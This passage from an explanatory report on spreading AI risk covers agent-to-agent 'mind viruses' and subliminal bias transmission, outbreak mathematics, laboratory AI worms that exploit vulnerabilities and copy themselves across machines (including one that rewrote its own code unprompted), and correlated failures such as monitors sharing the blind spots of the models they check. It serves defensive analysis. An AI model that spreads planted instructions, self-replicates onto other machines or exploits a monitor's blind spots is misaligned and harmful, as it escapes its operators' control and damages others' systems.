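In a second test, with three agents, Weckbecker and colleagues looked for an effect on truthfulness. They compared numbers that made the first agent more accurate on a quiz about common misconceptions with numbers that made it less accurate. The third agent's accuracy differed by an average of 0.4 percentage points between the two. By comparison, openly telling a model to be misaligned lowered its accuracy by about 15 points. The ICML conference lists *Thought Virus* with the subtitle "Spreading Subliminal Biases in Multi-Agent Systems", which fits these results better than the original wording, "Viral Misalignment".

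A trait that weakens at each step is unlikely to take over a large population. The association between a number and an animal is also specific to a model, so the trait should fade out when it reaches agents that run on a different one. The experiment tested two models, both small and from 2024. It still matters for defence because it shows that a message can influence an agent without containing anything a filter could catch.

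### The reproduction number

All these experiments measure how likely one agent is to infect another. Whether an infection grows also depends on how many agents each host meets. The reproduction number combines the two:

R = c × p,

where c is the number of agents that an infected agent meets while it is infectious, and p is the chance that it infects each of them. If R is above 1, each generation of infections is larger than the last. If R is below 1, the infection dies out. Papadopoulos and colleagues express the same condition by saying that a mind virus tends to grow exponentially when agents interact with more than 1/p others.

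Suppose p is 16 per cent, a figure from the illustration of the chain, and each infected agent meets ten others. Then R is 10 × 0.16 = 1.6, so each infected agent infects 1.6 others on average. Starting from one infected agent, the second generation contains about 2.6 new infections and the tenth about 110, provided plenty of uninfected agents remain. At this value of p, the infection grows only if each infected agent meets more than six others.

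The measured rates were higher. At 55 per cent, ten contacts would give an R of 5.5. But that rate came from the best texts the search had found, in meetings between two agents that mostly had nothing else to do, so it is closer to a worst case than to a typical value.

Zhang and colleagues multiply the success rates from their trials by an assumed five contacts. This gives a projected 5 × 0.84 = 4.20 new infections per round of contact for MiniMax M2.5 and 5 × 0.40 = 2.00 for Kimi K2.5. An agent that carried the worm for many rounds would infect more. However, they expect real spread to be slower than in their tests, because other messages would compete for the agents' attention and people might notice the requests.

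### How far an outbreak goes

An outbreak with an R above 1 doesn't always reach everyone. The standard way to calculate its final size comes from the epidemic model that Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927, which *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites in its own account of failures among agents. The model assumes that hosts recover and are then immune. If z is the share of a large population that has been infected by the end,

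z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

An agent escapes infection if it receives no contact capable of passing the infection on. If a share z of the population is infectious at some point, and each of those agents makes R such contacts, the average agent receives Rz of them. If the contacts fall at random, the chance of receiving none is e^(−Rz), which must equal the share that escapes, 1 − z. For R = 1.6, z is about 0.64, so the outbreak reaches about 64 per cent of agents.

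If 40 per cent of the agents are immune from the start, perhaps because they carry a warning that works, four in ten contacts reach agents that can't be infected, and R falls to 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96. A few infections may still occur, but a large outbreak can't develop. In general, preventing a large outbreak requires an immune share above 1 − 1/R, where R is the value without immunity. The table applies both formulas to the example and to the two projections for OpenClaw, on the generous assumption that each infected agent recovers after one round and stays immune.

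| R | Share of agents eventually infected | Immune share needed to prevent an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 64% | 37.5% |
| 2.0 | 80% | 50% |
| 4.2 | 98% | 76% |

When agents can recover and become immune, an outbreak misses some of them because the last carriers recover before every agent has been infected. As more agents become immune, more of each carrier's contacts are with agents it can't infect. With an R of 1.6, each carrier infects fewer than one new agent, on average, once the uninfected share falls below 62.5 per cent. The infection continues to spread for a while after that, but carriers recover faster than new ones appear.

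If infected agents never recover, they keep exposing others, so any agent that isn't immune and can be reached through some chain of contacts will eventually be infected, even if the chance at each contact is small. This is the more worrying case for agents with memory files, because the infected OpenClaw agents never removed the infectious text themselves. Recovery depends on an owner, or perhaps another agent, cleaning the files.

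Cleaning without immunity falls between these two cases, because a cleaned agent can be infected again. Zhang and colleagues model this in a population of 40,000 agents. If owners clean 5 per cent of infected agents in each round, the infected share settles at 95 to 97 per cent, depending on the model. If they clean half, it still settles at 37 to 58 per cent.

The formulas make two assumptions that are unlikely to hold for real agents. One is that any agent is equally likely to meet any other. But a company's agents mostly deal with each other, which can slow or confine an outbreak. This clustering can also make immunity less useful than it would be if immune agents were spread evenly. If 40 per cent of all agents are immune but they all belong to a few companies, an outbreak can still spread widely among the others.

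The other assumption is that all hosts are alike, but they differ in susceptibility, as the contrast between Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 shows, and in how many others they infect. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tracked infections that passed between agents through the files they wrote and read, and the three biggest spreaders directly infected 19, 16 and 12 others. When spread is this uneven, most infected agents infect few others or none, so many outbreaks end early, but an outbreak can grow quickly if it reaches an agent whose files many others read. Checking the files of the few agents with many readers could therefore prevent a disproportionate amount of spread.

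### How limited the risk is

Papadopoulos and colleagues found "a real but currently limited risk", based partly on evidence from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of active agents at its peak. After removing a large spam campaign, they searched about 700,000 posts and found roughly 2,000 that seemed to be attempts to start a mind virus. In nearly every case, one or a few accounts had written most of the posts, and activity ended soon after those accounts stopped posting. The one possible exception was a mock religion called Crustafarianism, which continued a little longer without its main promoter, but it was also popular with people elsewhere online, so the agents' human owners may have spread some of it.

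In an experiment on a local imitation of Moltbook, a search failed to produce any text that spread through posts alone, partly because unrelated posts diluted the message. One attempt did spread moderately well on Gemini 3 Flash, but it relied partly on conventional malicious software to rewrite the agent's instructions.

There are also practical reasons to expect few such attacks for now. A mind virus takes effort to produce and often fails on models other than those it was developed on. An attacker may not even need one. The agents in a typical coding team share a machine, so taking over one is enough. On a social network, flooding the site with posts is easier.

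These reasons depend on how people use agents today, and Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that the risk may change rapidly as networks of agents grow. If companies give specialised agents separate permissions, a message may have to pass through several agents to reach the one with the necessary permissions. More connections would also increase c, so an idea with a low chance of transmission could cross the threshold without becoming more persuasive. Once many agents are infected, their owners would have to reset most of them at about the same time, or make them immune, to stop the idea from returning. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises a separate concern, based on cases including the Hugging Face attack, that good behaviour by individual agents may not carry over to groups.

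The verdict seems right for now, but it depends more on current habits than on any fixed limit. For the question of extinction, the most reassuring finding is that the payloads that could do the most damage tend to spread least, at least where models recognise the harm. The least reassuring is that the sandbox stopped the OpenClaw worm completely but was switched off in every configuration the researchers could read. Every infection in these experiments began with text that someone had designed or planted. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that mind viruses might also arise by themselves, for instance if ideas in AI-written text entered the training data of later models, but they leave that possibility to future research.

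## AI programs that copy themselves from machine to machine

An AI worm installs its own agent on each computer it breaks into. A mind virus, by contrast, can spread only to computers where someone already runs an agent that will read it. Researchers have built a working AI worm and tested parts of others, always on machines they controlled.

### What an AI worm needs

A worm needs a way into the next machine and a copy of itself that will run there. Whoever writes an ordinary worm prepares both in advance, by picking a flaw in some widely used program and writing code that exploits it. The worm then attacks every machine it reaches in the same way, which can take seconds. It can't get into machines whose owners have installed an update that repairs the flaw. Some worms carry exploits for several flaws, but the set is still fixed in advance.

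An AI worm uses a language model to work out how to break into each machine. If one approach fails, the model can produce another, so a patch closes only one of the possible routes. But the worm needs somewhere to run the model, usually a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing, with enough memory for the model's weights. The weights take up many gigabytes, far more than the code of an ordinary worm. The worm can copy them to every new host, or it can keep the model on a few powerful machines and have the other infected machines send requests there.

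### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of Toronto, chose the second arrangement. Their worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Only five of the 33 machines on their test network represented computers with such a GPU. The rest were servers, workstations and small connected devices that could help the worm spread but couldn't run its model.

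On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained full control of 23.1 machines and infected 20.4 machines per run. In two of the fifteen runs, the chain of copies reached a seventh generation.

The paper also states that the worm exploited 73.8 per cent of the network, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats the figure. But 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70 per cent. The 73.8 per cent seems to be the share of identified vulnerabilities that the worm exploited, since 23.1 is 73.8 per cent of 31.3. The paper's 61.8 per cent for working copies is a share of all 33 machines.

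Most of the worm's 954 attempts to copy itself failed. It found the right vulnerability in 785, gained full control of the machine in 346 and produced a working copy in 306, just under a third. The most common problem was that the model chose a sensible attack but made mistakes in the code. The worm spread anyway because its copies kept returning to machines where earlier attempts had failed.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended. When the worm was given the published advisories, it took control in 41 of 67 attempts. This is a serious problem for defences that rely on patching. In 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for months, but many owners still hadn't installed it. A worm that could use a flaw within days of its announcement would find far more machines unpatched.

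The test conditions favoured the worm, however. Every machine had at least one planted vulnerability and could connect to every other, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. The researchers had only 30 GPUs for many parallel tests, so they let all the copies share a pool of computing power. The main runs therefore didn't test whether the worm could set up its model on a captured machine. In a separate test with real GPUs, it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers also wrote the tools that installed each copy, because the model made too many errors without them. Trevor Horwitz, head of security at TrustNet, told TechTarget that real company networks are messier than a laboratory's, which makes it harder for a worm to spread.

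Several times the worm rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, though nobody had told it to improve itself. The researchers had expected to lose control of anything inside an infected machine, so they contained the worm from outside. If someone released such a worm with built-in limits on where it could spread, they couldn't count on those limits surviving.

### Copying on command

Earlier studies tested whether a model could copy itself at all. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China gave two open-weight models basic tools and told them to replicate. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that over ten trials, Meta's model produced a separate working copy in 50 per cent of cases and Alibaba's in 90 per cent. In one version of the test, the model also had to instruct its copy to do the same, which could in principle continue forever. But neither model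 had to break into another computer, which is the hardest part for a worm.

RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of their owner's systems, installing them elsewhere, and staying there for a long time. The researchers tested five leading models on 86 tasks. The models succeeded at many of the components and were improving quickly, but the researchers judged that they did not yet pose a credible threat.

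A year later, Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, ran a test that also required AI agents to break into other computers. The agents had to find their own way into three targets with different vulnerabilities, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that over twelve months the success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's models and from 0 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's. In one run, Qwen 3.6, a fairly small open-weight model, moved from a computer in the United States to others in Canada, Finland and India. It left a working copy in each country and took about 50 minutes per move.

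Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* describes the successful models as copying their own weights. An open-weight model can do that if it has access to its own files. But Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their commercial models on their own servers, so an agent using one of those models presumably had to install a different model. If so, the 81 per cent measures how often an agent could break into a machine and leave a working AI system there. That ability is enough for a worm, but it doesn't mean that Claude copied its own weights to another machine.

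Palisade also simulated what would happen if the copies never ran out of targets, and got about 13,000 copies after twelve hours. Most of that result comes from assuming unlimited targets, since anything that doubles every 50 minutes doubles 14 times in just under twelve hours, and 2^14 is 16,384. The actual test had three kinds of target, all deliberately vulnerable. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who was not involved, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. He thought that sending 100 gigabytes across a network for every new victim would give the attacker away.

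### Small models on household devices

A worm that could run on cheap gadgets would not need to find powerful computers. Anthropic published experiments on this possibility on 12 October 2026, described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. In the first, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about nine billion weights, set up the software for running an AI model on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, the researchers linked 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran a 26-billion-weight model across all of them. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or roughly one short word every two and a half seconds.

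The third experiment tested spread across eight simulated Android devices, each with an entry point that the researchers had left open. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion weights, got through all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. But it was much too big to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each one. None of the other open-weight models in the test could finish the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

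An AI worm that can run on household gadgets doesn't exist yet, even in the laboratory, because the models that can manage the spreading are too large for those devices. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that Anthropic expects small models to be capable of autonomous replication by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, with small worms that carry their own weights following soon afterwards. This forecast is a loose guide because it extrapolates from an index of general AI ability rather than from a series of replication tests. When Anthropic published it, small models still couldn't complete the whole process reliably.

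Such a worm would also be very slow to infect each new device, but it could still spread widely because its copies would work in parallel. At the speeds measured on the TV boxes, Anthropic estimates that the nine-billion-weight model would take 28 to 51 hours to get a model running on a new device, and the larger one 71 to 150 hours. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices, about as many as the Kimwolf botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control) had at its peak, would take some 6,300 years of agents' time even at the fastest rate. That total would be divided among all the copies. A worm that doubled every three days would pass two million devices after 21 doublings, or nine weeks, provided that every copy kept spreading and vulnerable devices remained easy to find.

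The resulting swarm would have little computing power. Anthropic estimates that two million boxes in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies of the larger model, with the combined output of roughly 40 H100s, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU. Five ordinary AI servers hold that many GPUs. In an AFP report carried by ETV Bharat, the researchers called their estimates of speed and reach rough because they came from one type of gadget and one past botnet. Varun Chandrasekaran noted in the same report that nobody had independently verified the work.

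### How ordinary worms have ended

No AI worm had been publicly confirmed outside a laboratory by mid-October 2026. O'Reilly knew of none in May, and according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*, Anthropic stressed that it had not shown a rogue system spreading across real household devices. The lack of reports doesn't prove that there has been no outbreak, because a stealthy worm might escape notice for a time. The only real outbreaks available for comparison are those of ordinary worms.

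The Morris worm of November 1988 is the closest precedent for an accident. Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program with no destructive payload, but a design mistake made it reinfect the same machines until they were too overloaded to do other work. It is usually roughly estimated to have reached 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. Administrators removed it within days by disconnecting machines and sharing fixes.

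WannaCry and NotPetya, both released in 2017, were deliberately harmful. WannaCry encrypted the files on hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. An accidental kill switch in its code halted the attack after seven hours. NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world. It moved mainly through organisations' internal networks, and victims recovered by wiping and rebuilding their machines.

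*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that the WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion of economic damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Modest changes to their code could have made both far more damaging. The paper estimates that a worst-case version, with no lucky kill switch and no restraint in its design, could plausibly cause around $100 billion of damage.

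That would be an enormous loss, but it is about 0.1% of the world's annual economic output. Money is a poor measure of danger to life, since a short failure in a hospital or a water plant might cost little and kill many. The record shows that worms can reach a large share of vulnerable machines, and that people regained control fairly quickly in these three cases. Two of the outbreaks spread further or did more harm than their makers had intended.

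### How AI could make worms more common

Halstead and Righetti, both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, look at the more immediate risk of people using AI to write ordinary destructive worms. The worms they model don't need to carry an AI model.

The argument starts from the difficulty of releasing a major worm. Individual hackers did so regularly between 1998 and 2005, but better security has since made this much harder, and states carried out the recent large attacks. Most attackers lack an "elite exploit", meaning one that works against widely used software, needs no action by the victim, and gives the attacker extensive control. A leak can remove this obstacle. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked such exploits, developed by the US National Security Agency, and within two months the worms WannaCry and NotPetya were using them.

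Halstead and Righetti then ask what would follow if AI removed the same obstacle. In their scenario, access to a leading AI model lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. They assume by default that the model is open-weight and has no safeguards. They multiply estimates of how many people would be able and willing to launch a worm by the likely damage, and estimate that expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

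They also put the scenario to a panel of security experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Under the scenario, the panel's median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Its median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and they disagreed widely about how willing states would be and how capable mid-level attackers are. Halstead and Righetti treat the results as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

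The median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to reach this level in 2029, and the median expert expected 2031. Both dates now look late, because the panel answered before Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, which was much better at developing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti don't think their threshold has been met, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards had been released when they wrote, but they find it hard to rule out that an equally capable open-weight model would meet it.

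If this assessment is right, worms are more likely to spread but not much more lethal. More people could start outbreaks, and each new outbreak is another chance for a worm to behave in ways its author didn't intend. But even in the worst cases, the harm is damaged data and lost business.

### Whether a worm with no off switch can be stopped

No AI company can switch off a worm that runs on stolen hardware. In the worm designed by Guan and colleagues, infected machines without a GPU depend on those that have one, so cleaning all the machines that run the model would leave the others unable to plan an attack. Guan and colleagues argue that if any group of infected machines were disabled, the rest could carry on and reinfect those that had been cleaned, but this can't be true of the group that runs the model. Defenders could look for those machines first. A worm made of small models on household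 devices would not have this weakness, although it would be far slower.

Speed determines how quickly defenders have to act. Suppose a worm doubles every T days when nobody interferes. Each copy then produces ln 2 / T new copies per day. If owners clean an infected machine after D days on average, each copy produces

R = D × ln 2 / T

new copies in its lifetime, which is the reproduction number again. The worm dies out if R is below 1, so D has to be less than about 1.44 × T. For a worm that doubles every three days, owners would need to clean machines within 4.3 days on average. For one that doubled every 50 minutes, as in Palisade's simulation, they would have about 72 minutes.

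A company with a security team might well clean its infected machines within four days. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of a small, undefended network because each target required hundreds of requests to the model, and Guan and colleagues agree that this gives defenders more time than an ordinary worm would. But hardly anyone checks a cheap TV box for malicious software. If owners took 60 days on average to clean their boxes, R would be about 14 for the worm that doubles every three days. If cleaned boxes could be infected again, the infected share of vulnerable devices would settle at around 93 per cent. A worm could therefore quite plausibly persist on neglected hardware once small models are capable of spreading this way. Anthropic's researchers draw a similar conclusion. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes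 their advice to prepare for a world in which such replicators "are here to stay".

A worm that persists may still fail to reach most of the world's computers. Ordinary botnets have survived on poorly secured devices for decades without threatening civilisation. To reach better-protected machines, a worm has to avoid notice and get past segmentation, which divides a network so that one infected computer can contact only a few others. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, Anthropic expects a worm to face a trade-off between stealth and speed, because sending weights to new hosts and passing messages between devices that share a model both create unusual traffic.

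Defenders can use AI too, and they can run larger models on their own hardware, whereas a worm is limited to the machines it captures. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm into a tool that finds and repairs vulnerabilities. Halstead and Righetti's panel thought that giving vetted defenders a new model four months before its open-weight release would reduce the risk, though several members doubted that four months was long enough. Finding flaws faster also achieves little unless people install the patches.

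These limits would constrain a hybrid worm least. Tom's Hardware also describes this design, which would use ordinary code for routine work and call a model only when something unexpected blocked it. Most infected machines wouldn't need a GPU or a copy of the weights, so the worm could spread quickly and quietly while still adapting to patches. Nobody has published a test of one at scale. The limits would also weaken for other designs as manufacturers put AI chips into more household devices and small models improve. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet within a year. Anthropic's own experiments are far from showing that AI can do this.

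Unlike NotPetya, an AI worm needs its hosts to keep working, often for days, while the model finds the next target. A payload that wrecked each machine on arrival would destroy the computing power the worm depended on. To do the most damage, the worm would have to spread harmlessly for weeks and then turn destructive everywhere at about the same time. An attacker could plan that, but it is unlikely to happen by accident. An accident like the Morris worm's, in which the copying itself overwhelms the machines, is easier to imagine, but it would also slow the worm down.

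## Faults that many AI systems share without contact

Worms and mind viruses take time to spread, which gives defenders a chance to stop them. In a common-mode failure, the systems already share the flaw, so it could affect a large share of the world's AI systems before anyone knew there was a problem.

### Why copies make poor backups

Engineers often protect against failure by giving several systems the same job, on the assumption that they won't all fail at once. Suppose each of ten systems fails in 1 per cent of cases. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together in only one case in 10^20 (a probability of 0.01^10). If they are copies of one system and always behave identically, all ten fail together in 1 per cent of cases.

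Even a small overlap in the causes of failure removes most of the protection that independent systems would give. Suppose each of ten systems fails in 1% of cases. A tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that affects all ten, and the rest are independent. All ten then fail together in about 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of cases, or once in 1,000. That is far closer to the rate for identical copies (once in 100) than to the rate for fully independent systems (once in 10^20).

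Copies of a language model don't always give the same answer, because the software usually adds some randomness when it picks each word. The copies still make many of the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten agents running one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between any two agents' errors averaged 0.70, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both err on exactly the same questions. For N agents with error correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

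N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.70 are therefore equivalent to 10/7.3, or about 1.4, independent agents. As the number of agents grows, this figure approaches 1/0.70, which is also about 1.4, so a thousand agents would be hardly any better than ten. In the experiment, the ten-agent market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2 per cent of the time.

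A shared flaw causes a simultaneous failure only if something triggers it in many places at about the same time. The trigger could be a date, a market crash, a news story that many agents read, or an update from the supplier. Without a common trigger, the flaw would produce scattered errors that people could deal with one at a time.

### Different models make similar mistakes

Using models from several companies should reduce shared faults, but it doesn't eliminate them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

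These figures cover only the questions that both models missed, so they don't mean that 60 per cent of all errors are shared. When both models were wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

Shared faults matter for containment if people use one AI system to check another. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same ones. An AI monitor could likewise miss a fault that it shares with the system it checks.

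Similar results hold for programs written by AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites John Knight and Nancy Leveson's older finding that programs written independently by people failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems. When five programs voted on each output, reliability improved only 44 per cent as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. When one model had written all the programs, the figure was below 30 per cent.

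Models that give different answers to open-ended questions may still share many failures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten sets of test questions. Pairs whose open-ended answers differed most in meaning shared about as many failures as pairs whose answers differed least. A measure that used a file-compression program to detect shared patterns in the text was a better predictor of shared failures. The most different pairs by that measure still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

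The idea that models are too alike faces a serious objection. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards, accounting for some questions being harder than others. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it reversed. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot common to every model would look like a hard question. They concluded that they couldn't determine from the data which explanation was right.

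The systems would fail together under either explanation, but the remedy differs. A differently trained model might avoid a blind spot that came from similar training, while a task that is hard for every model needs a different kind of safeguard. Begin and colleagues offer some evidence that training matters. Teaching a model to prefer answers that people rate highly, a standard step in building chatbots, raised the correlation between its copies' errors from 0.56 to 0.80 in one small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one.

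In tests using trick questions, models from different families had an error correlation of 0.40. If two systems each fail with probability p, and their failures have correlation ρ, the chance that both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 1 per cent and ρ at 0.40, both fail in about one in 250 cases, compared with one in 10,000 if their failures were independent. This is only an illustration, because the measured correlation may not apply to rare, dangerous failures.

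### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty configuration file sent more than 8 million Windows systems into a loop of crashing and restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The file, which was not an AI model, was for a security program made by the American company CrowdStrike that runs on customers' machines and looks for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) states that the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27.

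CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a feature that expected 21 pieces of information when the program supplied only 20. Customers had been running the flawed version since as early as February without trouble, because earlier files accepted any value for the 21st item and so the program never tried to read it. The July file required a specific value, so the program tried to read the missing item and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the problem because they also accepted any value for that item. The flaw had spread over months, but the file that triggered it reached every connected machine within about an hour.

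Withdrawing the file protected computers that had been offline, but it didn't repair the ones that had crashed. Many couldn't stay running long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to fix them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines were online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July. Since the number normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, recovery was essentially complete after ten days.

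Macs and Linux machines were unaffected, so variety in operating systems limited the damage. A slower release would have limited it too. CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of the program itself, but not these files. It now sends each file to a small group of machines first and checks for problems before sending it to more.

### Faults inherited through training

Developers often build new models from existing ones. They may continue training another model's weights, which is called fine-tuning, or train one model on text that another has produced. Both methods can pass on faults, and a fault passed on through text isn't always visible in it.

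In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a striking example called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers told a "teacher" model, for instance, that it loved cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded outputs containing anything but numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named cats, although the word never appeared in that training data.

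The effect in those experiments depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model, or a closely matched one. A simplified version of the mathematical explanation shows why. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how small changes in weights alter the model's output on the number task. The teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about JΔ. A student that starts from the same weights and takes one small training step, of size η, towards the teacher's output changes its own weights by

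δ = η JᵀJΔ.

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. Whatever the task, imitating the teacher never moves the student's weights against the change that produced the trait, and it usually moves them partly in the same direction. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different too, and there is no reason to expect an overlap with a love of cats.

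Later experiments found that a shared base model helps a great deal but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of training runs on very small models, varying what the teacher and student models had in common. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student trained on ordinary numbers did.

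| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every comparison | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, with training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

A trait can also survive several rounds of copying. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a model a preference for owls, trained a fresh copy of the base model on numbers it generated, and repeated this for ten generations. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 100 per cent to 55.6 per cent in the first generation and 21.1 per cent in the tenth. The untrained base model never mentioned them. When the researchers left out the system prompt they had used in training, the tenth generation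 didn't mention owls either, but they still found traces of the preference in its internal activity. A safety test could therefore miss an inherited trait if its conditions differed slightly from those in training.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's weights instead of using the very common method of training a small add-on, which takes less computation. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect when adjusting all the weights, but only in a very small model. Ordinary language may transmit preferences better than numbers do. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), two of five animal preferences passed strongly through paraphrased text, and Tang and colleagues cite two other studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text.

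Subliminal learning can spread a flaw only as fast as people train new models. The number experiments also suggest that the effect is strongest among closely related models, which are likely to share faults anyway. Subliminal learning could therefore leave a hidden flaw in a large family of models, but there is much less evidence that it could put the same serious flaw in nearly all models.

### Narrow training with broad effects

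A small mistake in training can also damage a model's behaviour far beyond the task it was trained on, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In the original experiments, which Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025, models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. If a supplier made such a mistake in an update, every customer would receive a model with much wider problems than its developers had tested for.

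Replications have been mixed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, but notes that the measured amount depends substantially on the grader and threshold. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Stopping training earlier usually prevented the effect and kept over 90 per cent of the performance on the intended task. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), an apparent cure depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data.

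Some fixes leave a problem that is harder to find. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work on three fixes that made bad answers rarer overall but left some that appeared only in particular contexts. Such a model could pass its tests and then misbehave when one of those contexts came up, much as CrowdStrike's program worked until a file made it read the 21st item.

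### Whether the supplier can take a fault back

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the worry about concentration in 2021. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises their argument that when many institutions use the same model, they all make the same errors and lose the benefit of having several decision-makers. If most hospitals, banks and power companies relied on one supplier's model, a bad update could affect all of them within minutes.

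But the same concentration lets one company repair the fault for all its customers, whereas a fault shared by fifty suppliers' models would need fifty separate repairs. A supplier that runs its model on its own servers could switch every customer back to an earlier version without anyone visiting crashed machines, so recovery could be much faster than it was after the CrowdStrike outage.

Returning to an earlier version of a model works only if the supplier notices the fault and has a version without it. A crash is obvious, but a model that gives plausible wrong answers may do harm for weeks, especially if the system checking it makes the same errors. If the fault has been there since the base model, the only immediate remedy may be to switch the service off, which cuts off everyone who depends on it at once. No supplier can withdraw open-weight models that other people have downloaded, or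 new models built from those copies.

Switching back doesn't undo what agents have already done, such as deleting records or changing a machine's settings. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, recommends saving checkpoints so that an organisation can return its agents to a known good state. It also recommends using different models for different agents, particularly where one model evaluates another's work.

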